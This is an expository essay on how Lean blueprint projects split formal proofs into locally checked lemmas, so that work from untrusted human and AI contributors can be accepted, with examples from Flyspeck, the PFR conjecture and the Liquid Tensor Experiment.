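# Checking proofs lemma by lemma: how blueprint projects accept work from untrusted contributors, and whether other fields can do the same

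## Formal proofs, lemmas and the programs that check them

A proof assistant is a language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. One such language, Lean, has become the usual setting for AI-assisted formal mathematics, together with Mathlib, its main community library of mathematics (Xie, Liu and Zhang, *MathlibPR*, 2026). Teams working in Lean often split a long proof into small statements, let anyone try to prove them, and keep the proofs that the computer accepts. Some contributors are strangers to the team, and some are AI systems.

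### Axioms, lemmas and theorems

A mathematical proof starts from axioms, which are statements mathematicians agree to assume, and definitions, which fix what words mean. For example, an even integer is defined as one that equals 2k for some integer k. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms and definitions, and its proof is the reasoning that shows this. A lemma is a theorem that someone proves in order to use it in a bigger proof.

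A small example has all of these parts except the axioms, which stay in the background.

- Lemma A: the sum of two even integers is even. Proof: call them 2j and 2k; then 2j + 2k = 2(j + k).
- Lemma B: an even integer times any integer is even. Proof: (2j)m = 2(jm).
- Theorem: if a and b are even, then a² + b is even. Proof: a² is a times a, so it is even by Lemma B, and adding b gives an even number by Lemma A.

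A lemma or theorem has a statement, which is what it asserts, and a separate proof, which establishes that statement. The proof of the theorem uses the statements of the two lemmas but not their proofs, so someone could replace the proof of Lemma B with a longer one without changing the theorem's proof.

A theorem's statement can be far shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive integers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more, which a schoolchild can read. Andrew Wiles completed the proof with Richard Taylor in the 1990s. According to Lean's account of the effort to formalize it, the proof draws on algebraic number theory, differential geometry, harmonic analysis and other fields.

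### What a published proof leaves out

The three short proofs above skip steps. Writing 2j + 2k = 2(j + k) uses the distributive law, and writing (2j)m = 2(jm) uses the rule that regrouping the factors of a product doesn't change it. Nobody writes these rules down, because any reader can supply them. In a research paper the missing steps are larger, and fewer readers can supply them.

Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led a project that checked a difficult theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean, finishing in July 2022. Their 2023 paper, *Abstraction Boundaries and Spec Driven Development in Pure Mathematics*, describes several habits that make papers hard to check. Authors omit assumptions that everyone in their specialty makes. They apply a lemma after verifying its main conditions but skip minor ones, such as that some number is positive. Sometimes they cite the *proof* of a lemma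 instead of its statement, because the proof happens to show more than the statement claims. This last habit is the worst for dividing up the work of checking, because a reader can't rely on the lemma's statement and has to read its proof too. Papers of a hundred pages are now routine, and refereeing a complex result regularly takes several years.

Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language with a fixed set of permitted steps, so that a mechanical procedure can decide whether it is correct. Writing out every step is tedious, and much of the software around a proof assistant exists to reduce that tedium.

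### A theorem in Lean

The example below adapts one from *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's online textbook. An earlier line of the file declares p, q and r as statements. The arrow means "implies".

```
theorem chain (hpq : p → q) (hqr : q → r) : p → r :=
  fun hp =>
  hqr (hpq hp)
```

The theorem is named `chain`. Its two hypotheses, in brackets, are `hpq` (p implies q) and `hqr` (q implies r). The conclusion, that p implies r, is between the last colon of the first line and `:=`. Everything after `:=` is the proof. For example, suppose p is "n is divisible by 4", q is "n is even" and r is "n² is even". Given the two hypotheses, the theorem shows that if n is divisible by 4, then n² is even.

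A computer can check those last two lines using types. In most programming languages, each expression has a type, which records what kind of thing it is. The expression 7 has the type "number", and a function that turns numbers into text has the type "number → text". If a programmer gives that function text instead of a number, the compiler reports a type error and stops. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a term (an expression) of that type. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes a proof of p and returns a proof of q.

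The second line of the proof of `chain` supposes that `hp` is a proof of p. In the third, `hpq hp` applies the function `hpq` to `hp` and yields a proof of q, and applying `hqr` to the result yields a proof of r, as the conclusion requires. Lean checks the proof by checking types. If the author had swapped the functions and written `hpq (hqr hp)`, Lean would reject the line with a type error, because `hqr` takes proofs of q and `hp` is a proof of p. This is the same kind of error as supplying text where a number is expected.

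Once Lean has accepted a proof, the rest of the file doesn't depend on the proof's contents. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called "proof irrelevance". Commelin and Topaz write that the system keeps only one bit of information about a finished proof, namely that it is valid. Later proofs can therefore use a lemma's statement but not its proof, and an author who wants to reuse a construction from inside the proof must give it a separate definition. Lean's textbook adds that the computer can check many proofs in parallel, since checking one doesn't require the details of another. A separate argument is needed to explain why separately checked pieces add up to a correct whole.

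### The kernel and the tactics

Like other large pieces of software, Lean has bugs, so its designers gave one small part, the kernel, sole responsibility for accepting proofs. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, and the theory it implements is simple enough for other people to write independent kernels and compare the results.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics instead, which are commands that build a term step by step. *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture, proves in both styles that p and "p implies q" together give q. The direct proof is the term `fun f p => f p`. The tactic proof uses `intro f p`, which assumes the two hypotheses and names them, and then `exact f p`, which gives the expression `f p` as the proof. When Lean prints the term that the tactics built, it is the same as the direct proof.

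Other tactics are far more elaborate, and can search through thousands of lemmas or run a long program that nobody has fully tested. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users don't have to trust these tactics, because a tactic must still produce a term in the kernel's language. If a bug makes it produce a bad term, the kernel rejects the term and the user loses some time. The kernel also rejects wrong proofs written by a person or an AI model, so users don't have to trust the writer either. A determined attacker can still target the software around the kernel, which calls for extra defences.

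### Axioms and the placeholder sorry

The kernel accepts a proof relative to whatever axioms the proof uses. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, describes three that matter for ordinary mathematics:

- `propext`: if two statements each imply the other, they are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a collection has at least one member, one may obtain a member.
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians group objects together and treat each group as a single thing, related objects give equal results, as 1 and 13 name the same hour on a clock face.

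Anyone can declare further axioms, which is risky because Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is true or consistent with the others. Lean's manual gives an example that declares a false statement as an axiom and uses it to prove that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, since 2 = 5 does follow from the false axiom. Users can detect such axioms because Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, directly or through other theorems, and the command `#print axioms` lists them.

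The same bookkeeping makes `sorry` safe to use. An author who has a statement but no proof writes `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean issues a warning but lets everyone use the statement as a theorem, so one person can prove a result from Lemma A while another is still working on Lemma A. `sorry` works by appealing to a special axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything. In the editor, two blue check marks appear beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, but Lean's page on validating proofs warns that they appear even if the proof depends on a lemma that still relies on `sorry`. A careful user therefore checks the theorem's list of axioms for `sorryAx` before calling the theorem proved.

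### How a change enters Mathlib

Most proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a library that volunteers began in 2017, rather than starting directly from the axioms. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, which is undated, lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions from 588 contributors.

Mathlib lives in a repository, a shared store of files that keeps a record of every change. A contributor who wants to add a lemma opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the repository that others can inspect before it takes effect. A server then automatically rebuilds the project with the change in place and reports anything that fails, a step called continuous integration. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Mathlib this step also looks for extra axioms and for code that tampers with Lean's environment. It adds that beginners can propose new code without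 fear of breaking someone else's work, since if the code compiles, the existing proofs are still valid.

Mathlib nonetheless requires a human maintainer to approve every pull request, and it had about thirty maintainers in 2025. They mostly rely on the machine to check correctness and ask whether a lemma is general enough, in the right file, and usable by later authors. Xie and colleagues collected 15,895 versions of pull requests that had all passed the build checks, of which 4,486 were later revised by their authors or never accepted into Mathlib. (Because of how the versions were chosen, this ratio is not a rejection rate.) They also gave a balanced sample of 1,000 versions to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, and it recognized only 12% of those that were not ready. Human review is also slow, with roughly 300 pull requests waiting and a median wait of around two weeks.

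Contributions to the library must pass tests of correctness and quality, and only the correctness test is mechanical. A project to prove a single theorem, with no plans to maintain the code for decades, can be much more relaxed about quality, because an ugly proof of a lemma serves it about as well as an elegant one.

### Referees, kernels and untrusted contributors

Journals rely on referees, experts who read a submitted paper and advise the editor. A referee judges the paper as a whole, including whether its result is interesting, but does not certify it. According to the essay *Accepted proofs* (2023), referees should make a good, serious effort to verify the details, but the author remains responsible for errors. A referee who has seen a type of argument before may check only the places where, in their experience, such arguments go wrong. Referees often know who the author is while remaining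 anonymous themselves, as *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) notes.

Reputation fills part of the gap, but relying on it can leave errors undetected for years. In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) describes two of his own errors. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied one of his papers in seminars and built on it. He discovered in 1999 or 2000, when he lectured on the material and Pierre Deligne checked every step, that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not stand as stated. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and a corrected argument appeared in 2006. The other error was in a 1989 paper with Michael Kapranov. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky continued to believe the result until 2013. Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, thought his reputation was partly responsible,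 because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Two cases are not enough to estimate how often journals publish false lemmas, but they show that many experts can read a paper over many years and miss an error that one reader could find by checking every line.

A kernel checks every line submitted to it. Its input is a term and a type, without the author's name, so a Fields medallist and an anonymous contributor get the same result for the same proof. The kernel doesn't assess whether the theorem is interesting, and it can't determine whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Lean's manual states this last limit plainly, and people have to check the statement themselves.

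Within that limit, a project can take proofs from an untrusted contributor, meaning a person or AI whose work is accepted only because it passes a check. The volunteers who helped formalize one recent theorem in combinatorics included computer scientists and people who simply enjoyed puzzles (Watkins, 2025, *Proof assistants (part 2)*).

If untrusted contributors supplied the parts of an argument and each part passed only a local check, how much can a group rely on the whole? And can people divide ordinary arguments, software, scientific reasoning and policy analysis in the same way, or does the method depend on something only formal mathematics has?

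## When correct pieces make a correct whole

An argument is locally checkable if a person or a program can check each step using only that step and the statements it relies on. In a formal proof, a step is a lemma and its proof, and it relies on the lemmas, definitions and axioms that the proof cites. Checking a step means checking that the proof establishes the lemma if the cited statements are true. A contributor can do this without knowing whether anyone has proved the cited statements, or what the lemma is for.

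Checking every lemma this way shows that each one holds if the results it relies on hold, but the team wants to prove the final theorem unconditionally. The argument that gets from one to the other is short, and a project can go wrong if any of the argument's assumptions fails.

### The composition argument

Draw a point for each lemma, and an arrow from it to every lemma that its proof cites. The resulting diagram is the dependency graph. Suppose that the graph is finite and that:

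- every proof passes its check against the exact statements it cites;
- the graph has no cycle, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a lemma back to itself;
- the proofs assume nothing except the axioms and the lemmas in the graph.

Then every lemma in the graph follows from the axioms, and so does the final theorem.

To prove this, we first list the lemmas so that each comes after every lemma it cites. Such a list exists because at least one lemma cites no others. If every lemma cited another, following the citations through a finite graph would eventually lead back to an earlier lemma, but the graph has no cycles. We put the lemma that cites no others first, remove it from the graph, and repeat with the rest. The first lemma on the list cites only axioms, so it follows from them. If all the lemmas before the kth follow from the axioms, then so does the kth, because its proof uses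 only the axioms and some of those earlier lemmas. By induction, every lemma on the list follows from the axioms.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that uses this principle to formalize mathematics. A proof on the platform can import theorems that nobody has proved yet, and the platform counts the parent theorem as verified once all the imported theorems are. The paper's running example is the sensitivity conjecture, a statement about networks that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Its top-level proof imports three main lemmas and a small helper, and a contributor can work on any of them without downloading the main theorem.

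During that project, one AI agent based a proof on an imported statement that was false because it lacked a boundary condition. A second agent disproved the statement, and the first supplied a corrected version. The original proof had correctly passed its check, since its conclusion did follow from the imported statement. But nobody could have proved the false statement, so the error could not reach the main theorem.

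### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

Suppose one contributor proves "7 is even" by citing the lemma "8 is odd" and subtracting 1. Another proves "8 is odd" by citing "7 is even" and adding 1. Each proof is correct given the other's statement, but both statements are false. Lean prevents this circle within a single file because a proof can cite only theorems that Lean has already accepted. A project that checks lemmas separately must either look for cycles or mark a lemma as proved only after marking everything it cites. Under the second rule, it would never mark either of these lemmas. In an ordinary paper, an author may use a fact and promise to justify it later. Commelin and Topaz note that readers may then feel they should check the finished argument for circularity.

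A lemma can also cause an error when someone cites it in a stronger form than its author proved. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" is true, but if a later step cites it as "every prime is odd", it follows that 2 is odd. Each contributor reasoned correctly from the statement they used, but the statements differed. Chen and colleagues' platform therefore requires the type of each submitted proof to match the type of the target theorem exactly.

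A lemma can be cited exactly as it was proved and still mislead if a definition it uses has since changed. Suppose a project defines the natural numbers as 1, 2, 3, ..., and someone proves that every natural number is at least 1. A colleague then changes the definition to include 0. The lemma reads the same, but anyone who cites it can now conclude that 0 is at least 1. Lean avoids this by rechecking whatever depends on the altered definition, and Chen and colleagues avoid it by forbidding edits to published statements. Journals have no such protection. Commelin and Topaz point out that Hassler Whitney's book on geometric integration calls a function smooth if it has one continuous derivative. Most mathematicians now use the word for functions with derivatives of every order, so a modern reader who sees a theorem in the book that some function is smooth may think Whitney proved it has derivatives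 of every order.

The last assumption fails if a contributor adds an axiom, as in the earlier proof that 2 = 5. A contributor who can't prove a hard lemma could declare it as an axiom and cite that, so a project has to check which axioms each submission relies on, as well as whether the proof checker accepts it.

Anthropic's AI agents finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem containing 29,511 theorems. The recheck they planned covered the same conditions: every proof's type had to match its statement, its axioms had to be the standard three plus the theorems it declared as imports, and the graph had to have no cycles.

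### What later proofs can use

The composition argument treats a finished lemma as a bare statement. Lean enforces this through proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of a statement are equal. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) expresses the rule in one line:

```
example (a : Prop) (h1 h2 : a) : h1 = h2 := by rfl
```

Here `a` is any statement, `h1` and `h2` are any two proofs of it, and `rfl` is the proof that a thing equals itself. Lean accepts `rfl` because it treats `h1` and `h2` as the same.

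Suppose Ann proves that some prime is greater than 100 by exhibiting 101, and Ben proves the same statement by exhibiting 103. A later proof can use the fact that such a prime exists, but not which prime the author exhibited. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so if a later proof could recover the exhibited prime, it would follow that 101 = 103. Lean prevents this with a rule, listed in its reference manual, that nobody can turn a proof into data such as a number, apart from some harmless exceptions.

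Unlike two proofs of the same lemma, two definitions of the same type may not be interchangeable. For example, one person could define a constant as 3 and another could define it as 5. Lean lets users hide a definition's contents from tactics, but Jannis Limperg notes in the same Zulip thread that the contents still matter. A team can therefore replace a lemma's proof without affecting the work that depends on it, but replacing a definition may affect much of that work.

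Mathematicians and programmers protect themselves from changes of that second sort with what Commelin and Topaz call abstraction boundaries. An abstraction boundary separates how something works inside from the properties that others may rely on, and a specification lists those properties. For example, the definition of a group lists the group axioms, and a theorem that uses only those axioms holds for every group, including groups of permutations and groups of matrices.

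Commelin and Topaz led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project whose team often wrote the specification first. They would declare that an object existed and had certain properties, put `sorry` in place of the construction, and let everyone start using it. Nobody could rely on the construction's internal details because it hadn't been written yet. If someone needed a further property, they added it to the specification as another task. Later the team had to extend one central construction, called Ext, to a wider class of inputs. Commelin and Topaz write that proofs that relied only on its listed properties should survive such a change, and Lean reports any that don't.

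Journal papers cross these boundaries whenever an author cites "the proof of Lemma X". For example, Euclid's theorem says that for every n there is a prime greater than n. The usual proof considers n! + 1 (the product of all the numbers up to n, plus 1), which must have a prime factor. No number from 2 to n divides n! + 1, so that prime is greater than n. The proof also shows that the prime is at most n! + 1, which the theorem doesn't state. If a later step uses this bound and cites "the proof of Euclid's theorem", a reader checking that step has to find the bound in the earlier proof. If an editor then replaces that proof with another correct one that gives no bound, the later step is no longer justified, even though every *statement* in the paper is unchanged. Stating the bound as a lemma avoids both problems.

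Commelin and Topaz describe a related habit of citing a whole section of another paper "slightly modified", with one assumption replaced by another. Nobody has written out the modified section, so a careful reader has to reconstruct it.

This approach works less well in parts of analysis, probability and combinatorics, where people reuse techniques with so many variations that Commelin and Topaz doubt a single theorem could reasonably cover them all. A project in such a field can still check each step locally, but its members may have to state and prove a new version of much the same lemma for each use.

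### The five conditions

Local checking is sufficient when an argument meets five conditions, and the failures above supply most of the reasons for them.

1. Exact statements. Each claim, including the definitions it uses, means the same thing to the person who proves it and the person who cites it. Otherwise both can do correct work on different claims, as with the primes and the number 2.
2. Sealed interfaces. Each step lists the statements it relies on and uses nothing else, neither the inside of another step's proof nor an unlisted assumption. Otherwise nobody can tell how much they have to read in order to check it.
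3. Lossless combination. If the cited statements are true and the step is valid, the conclusion is true, with no discount for the number of steps before it. Many everyday inferences lack this property. Most members of a chess club may be students at the local university, and most students there may be under 25, yet most of the club's members may be over 25.
4. Mechanical acceptance. A fixed procedure decides whether a step passes, and gives the same verdict whoever submitted it. The induction itself would work just as well with an infallible human judge. But people get tired, differ from one another and give in to persuasion, so a group that relies on their verdicts is again trusting someone.
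5. Agreed starting points. Everyone accepts the same list of things that need no proof, and nobody can add to it quietly. Otherwise a contributor can assume the very thing they were supposed to show.

The list omits the ban on cycles because the ban is easy to enforce once the rest is in place. When every step names what it relies on, a short program can search for cycles in any subject.

An argument that meets all five conditions establishes its final statement exactly as written. People still have to judge whether that statement matches what its authors meant.

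### The arithmetic of imperfect checking

No real checker is perfect, and small error rates add up over long proofs. If each of n steps is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, all are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% reliable, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At the same reliability, the chance that all 29,511 theorems in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are right would be about 1 in 7 trillion. To raise that chance to 99%, the error rate per theorem would have to be 1 − 0.99^(1/29,511), or about 3.4 in 10 million.

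These figures are for a flawless proof, but a theorem can be true without one. A lemma can be true even if its proof is wrong, and Voevodsky was able to replace his false lemma with a weaker one that served the same purpose. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) explains why mathematicians are so sure of long proofs, using a model of belief in which a lemma also becomes more credible when its consequences hold up. With an error rate of 1% per inference, belief in most of the theorems examined was close to certainty, and higher than confidence in any single step. This plausibly explains why experts feel confident, but it doesn't make them right, and Voevodsky's colleagues were confident for years. A project that takes proofs from strangers has more use for a low error rate than for confidence.

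Correlated errors change the calculation in two ways. Suppose again that each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly accepted, but that a single bug is responsible, so either all the steps are affected or none are. The chance that everything is right rises from 37% to 99.9%. (Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual error rates. For 29,511 steps at 3.4 in 10 million that sum is about 1%, so the target above doesn't depend on independence.)

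If two checkers each miss a given error once in 1,000 times, and their misses are independent, both miss it once in a million times, but if they share the flaw that causes the misses, the second check adds nothing. For this reason Anthropic's team also ran their proof through a kernel that other people had written separately in another programming language. Deliberate attacks also make errors correlated, since a contributor who finds a gap in the checker can exploit it every time. An error rate measured on honest work is then a poor guide to how often the checker will fail.

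Thomas Hales's survey *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) mentions both hardware errors and bugs in the proof checker's kernel. Stray particles can flip bits in computer memory. Running the check again will usually expose a flipped bit, but a kernel bug will be there on every run. Hales still judges formal proofs to be orders of magnitude more reliable than traditionally refereed papers.

### Structured proofs for human readers

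The computer scientist Leslie Lamport worked out a way of dividing proofs that needs no proof assistant. He recalls in a note on *How to Write a Proof* (Lamport, 1993) that he began with the usual series of lemmas proved in prose, and soon couldn't keep track of what he had and hadn't proved. In the paper, he proposes numbering every step and arranging the steps in levels, so that the proof of step 2 consists of steps 2.1, 2.2 and so on, each with a note of the facts it uses.

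In a later essay, *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) applies the method to a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook that a function is increasing on an interval if its derivative is positive throughout it. Spivak begins by taking two points a < b in the interval. Lamport finds that this step can't be justified, because the book's definition allows intervals with a single point or none. The sentence should have said that, by the definition of "increasing", it is enough to *assume* two such points and show that the function is larger at b. Spivak also uses the Mean Value Theorem without mentioning that the function has to be continuous, which follows from another theorem 36 pages earlier. These gaps don't cast doubt on the result, but they show that even an admired proof can leave out a lot.

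The numbering also limits which steps a proof can cite. The proof of step 3.3.4 can use steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not step 2.4.1, whose proof might depend on an assumption that holds only inside step 2. The condition of exact statements applies here too, because a claim proved under a temporary assumption is a different claim without that assumption.

Lamport's evidence for the method comes mostly from his own experience. He remembered finding a mistake in a textbook proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem twenty years earlier, but when he reread the proof, he could see nothing wrong with it. He found the mistake within minutes when he rewrote it as a structured proof. He and Martín Abadi also rewrote the proofs in one of their papers and discovered serious errors in almost all of them, although the theorems were correct. But another mathematician looked for the Schroeder–Bernstein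 mistake with the same method and missed it until he typed up his proof for Lamport to read. Lamport concludes that structured proofs make eliminating errors possible but "not inevitable".

A structured proof nearly meets the conditions on statements and interfaces, but it fails the condition on mechanical acceptance because a person still decides whether each step follows. Lamport included a machine-checked version of Spivak's proof in his essay, but he predicted that mathematicians wouldn't write completely formal proofs within 20 years. Commelin and Topaz's team finished one 11 years later.

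### Why spot checks miss the false step

The following well-known "proof" that 2 = 1 shows the difficulty with checking only a random sample of steps to save work.

1. Let a = b, with neither equal to zero.
2. Then a² = ab.
3. So a² − b² = ab − b².
4. So (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. So a + b = b.
6. So 2b = b.
7. So 2 = 1.

Of the six inferences, only the one from line 4 to line 5 is wrong, because it divides by a − b, which is zero. A reader who checks two of the six at random will miss it two times out of three. In a proof with 29,511 steps, one of them false, a random sample of 300 will include the false step about 1% of the time. Sampling is a good way to estimate how many items in a large batch are faulty, but a single false step is enough to invalidate a proof.

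Computer scientists have found a way to check a proof without reading every line, by writing it in a different format. Quanta Magazine (2022) compares a proof to a restaurant bill, which a diner normally has to add up line by line to check the total. In 1992, six computer scientists showed in two papers that one can always rewrite the bill, or any mathematical proof, so that a few queries are enough to check it. They called the new format a probabilistically checkable proof.

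Madhu Sudan's survey *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (2009) describes how to translate the question of whether an assertion has a proof of a given length into a logical formula made of many small clauses, each involving three variables. A proof then becomes a list of true and false values that satisfies every clause. One violated clause is enough to show an error, but that clause may be hard to find. For some false assertions, a list of values can satisfy all but one of n clauses, so checking one random clause catches the error with probability only about 1/n.

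The special encodings remove this weakness. If the assertion is false, anything written down as its proof will fail a noticeable share of the possible spot checks. In a version due to Johan Håstad, the verifier reads just three bits and catches a false assertion with probability close to one half. Repeating the check 20 times independently reduces the chance of being fooled to roughly one in a million and requires reading 60 bits. But the encoding makes proofs much longer. By an optimistic estimate, Håstad's version turned a proof of length n into one of length around n to the power of a million. Later encodings brought the length much closer to n, but they require the verifier to read more bits.

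Probabilistically checkable proofs reduce the verifier's work, but someone must already have the complete proof to produce Håstad's encoding. Local checking lets many people share the work of proving, because contributors to a Lean project can write steps separately and the project checks every step.

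## How a blueprint divides a proof into tasks

Before people can prove lemmas separately, someone has to choose the lemmas and state each one exactly. Lean projects record this plan in a blueprint, a document that divides a proof into definitions and lemmas and links each one to formal code. Mathematicians who have never used Lean can read it. The method predates the software and came from an effort to check a proof that had exhausted its referees.

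### Flyspeck's blueprint was a book

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined about 300 pages of text with long computer calculations. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years before giving up. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to check the proof by computer. It finished in August 2014.

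Hales called his book *Dense Sphere Packings* (2012) a blueprint because it gave the design of the formal proof the team planned to build. He had reorganized the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture to prepare for formalization. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) describes how the new version made every hypothesis explicit, kept the chapters as independent as possible, and broke long proofs into shorter lemmas. This let groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi work at the same time. Hales writes that any formal proof of a lemma advanced the project, "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced".

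The lemma numbers kept changing as the book changed, so the team gave each lemma a random seven-letter code and used it in both the book and the formal proof. For example, OUIJTWY is the code for the lemma that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to a right angle. Anyone could find the formal version of that lemma by searching for its code.

The team also split the calculations, breaking several hundred inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller ones and checking these in parallel, which took about 5,000 processor hours. To combine the results, they modified their main proof assistant, HOL Light, so that it accepted a theorem from another session only if its whole history of definitions and axioms was identical in both. This automatically enforced the condition of exact statements. One large piece lacked this protection because the Munich group had proved it in a different proof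 assistant, Isabelle. Hales translated its statement into HOL Light by hand, and he calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

### Entries, tags and colours

In 2020 Patrick Massot wrote software to do the same job for Lean. He made it for the sphere eversion project, which formalized Stephen Smale's theorem that one can turn a sphere inside out without tearing or creasing it, if the surface may pass through itself. Mathematicians write a blueprint in LaTeX, which they already use to typeset papers, and add a few tags. The software turns the file into a website with a dependency graph, and the same file still produces an ordinary PDF.

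The mathematician Terence Tao explained the software in a blog post in November 2023, using an example from his own project. That project formalized the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets that stay fairly small when one adds their members together. The proof relies on entropy, as the project's page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, explains. The entropy H[X] of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is: a constant has entropy 0, and a fair coin toss has entropy 1 bit. For independent X and Y, the Ruzsa distance between them is

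d[X;Y] = H[X − Y] − ½H[X] − ½H[Y].

If X and Y are two fair coin tosses, each worth 0 or 1, then X − Y is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, so the distance is 0.5.

Because the formula subtracts two terms, it isn't obvious that the distance can never be negative. The blueprint has a lemma for this, labelled "ruzsa-nonneg", which follows from another lemma, "ruzsa-diff":

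|H[X] − H[Y]| ≤ 2d[X;Y].

An absolute value is at least 0, so 2d[X;Y] is at least 0, and so is d[X;Y]. Slightly simplified, the entry for ruzsa-nonneg looks like this:

```
\begin{lemma}
  \label{ruzsa-nonneg}
  \lean{rdist_nonneg}
  \leanok
  \uses{ruz-dist-def}
  For any X and Y, we have $d[X;Y] \geq 0$.
\end{lemma}

\begin{proof}
  \leanok
  \uses{ruzsa-diff}
  Immediate from Lemma \ref{ruzsa-diff}.
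\end{proof}
```

The `\label` tag names the entry, and `\lean` gives the matching theorem's name in the Lean code. The `\uses` tag lists the entries that this one relies on. It appears twice because the statement needs only the definition of the distance, while the proof also needs ruzsa-diff. The `\leanok` tag also appears twice, once to record that the statement is in Lean and once for the proof.

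In the dependency graph, boxes stand for definitions and ovals for lemmas and theorems. The border of an oval shows the state of the statement, and the background shows the state of the proof. These are the default colours in PyPI's *Lean blueprints*, the software's guide:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Orange border | The blueprint needs more work before anyone can write the statement in Lean |
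| Blue border | The statement is ready for someone to write in Lean |
| Green border | The statement is in Lean |
| Blue background | The proof is ready for someone to write in Lean |
| Green background | The proof is in Lean |
| Dark green background | The proof is in Lean, and so are the proofs of everything it depends on |
| Dark green border | The result is already in Mathlib |

A volunteer looking for something to do can look for blue.

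### From sorry to a merged proof

Suppose the blueprint contains entries for both lemmas, and the definition of the distance is already in Lean. Work on ruzsa-nonneg then goes as follows.

1. Someone writes both statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof. The borders turn green.
2. A contributor claims ruzsa-nonneg by announcing it in the project's online chat, or in a discussion page linked from the entry. The claim only prevents two people from doing the same work.
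3. The contributor replaces the `sorry` with a proof and opens a pull request.
4. A server rebuilds the project and reports any errors. In *Blueprint for Lean 4* (Tao, 2023), a discussion that Tao began before starting his project, one developer put the usual time at about 26 minutes, much of it for generating documentation.
5. A maintainer merges the proof, and someone adds the second `\leanok`. The background turns green.

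With the technical hypotheses left out, the Lean code now looks like this:

```
lemma diff_ent_le_rdist (X Y) : |H[X] - H[Y]| ≤ 2 * d[X ; Y] := by
  sorry

lemma rdist_nonneg (X Y) : 0 ≤ d[X ; Y] := by
  linarith [abs_nonneg (H[X] - H[Y]), diff_ent_le_rdist X Y]
```

The first lemma, ruzsa-diff, still has no proof. The proof of the second, ruzsa-nonneg, gives two facts to `linarith`, a tactic that combines inequalities: an absolute value is at least 0, and ruzsa-diff holds.

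At this point ruzsa-nonneg is locally complete, meaning that its own proof has passed, but it isn't fully proved because it depends on a lemma that has no proof. The command `#print axioms rdist_nonneg` would still list `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. In *CFP* (Han, 2023), a discussion among Lean users about improving the software, Yaël Dillies says that lemmas often turn green before their prerequisites do, sometimes because a prerequisite is harder than expected and sometimes because people write up the consequences of a big theorem before the theorem itself.

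The remaining task is to prove ruzsa-diff. Learning the value of Y can't make X − Y more uncertain on average, and once Y is known, X − Y is exactly as uncertain as X. So H[X − Y] is at least H[X], and by the same argument it is at least H[Y]. The distance is then at least the larger of the two entropies minus their average, which is half the difference between them. Doubling both sides gives ruzsa-diff. Once this argument is also in Lean and everything it relies on has a proof, both ovals turn dark green.

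A lemma can be locally complete even if it depends on a false statement. Suppose that whoever wrote ruzsa-diff in Lean had left out the factor of 2. The statement would be false, because if X is a fair coin toss and Y is a constant, the left side is 1 and the distance is only 0.5. But the proof of ruzsa-nonneg would still pass, and its oval would still turn green. Once someone restored the factor, the proof of ruzsa-nonneg would still pass unchanged, though a proof that relied on the exact constant might not.

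### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Clausen and Scholze's theorem was a harder test. It is the technical core of a new theory that lets mathematicians treat parts of analysis as algebra. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem so far, but he wasn't entirely sure the proof was right. Commelin worried that he could spend two years checking it and other mathematicians wouldn't care, because they already trusted Scholze. So he asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the work's importance, according to Quanta Magazine (2021), and Scholze issued the challenge in December 2020.

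Scholze later explained that the proof was so hard to check because he had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'" while looking for it, and he thought readers would have the same problem. Dividing the proof addresses this problem. Commelin and Topaz write that contributors didn't have to understand the context of the whole project, so they could choose tasks in their own specialties.

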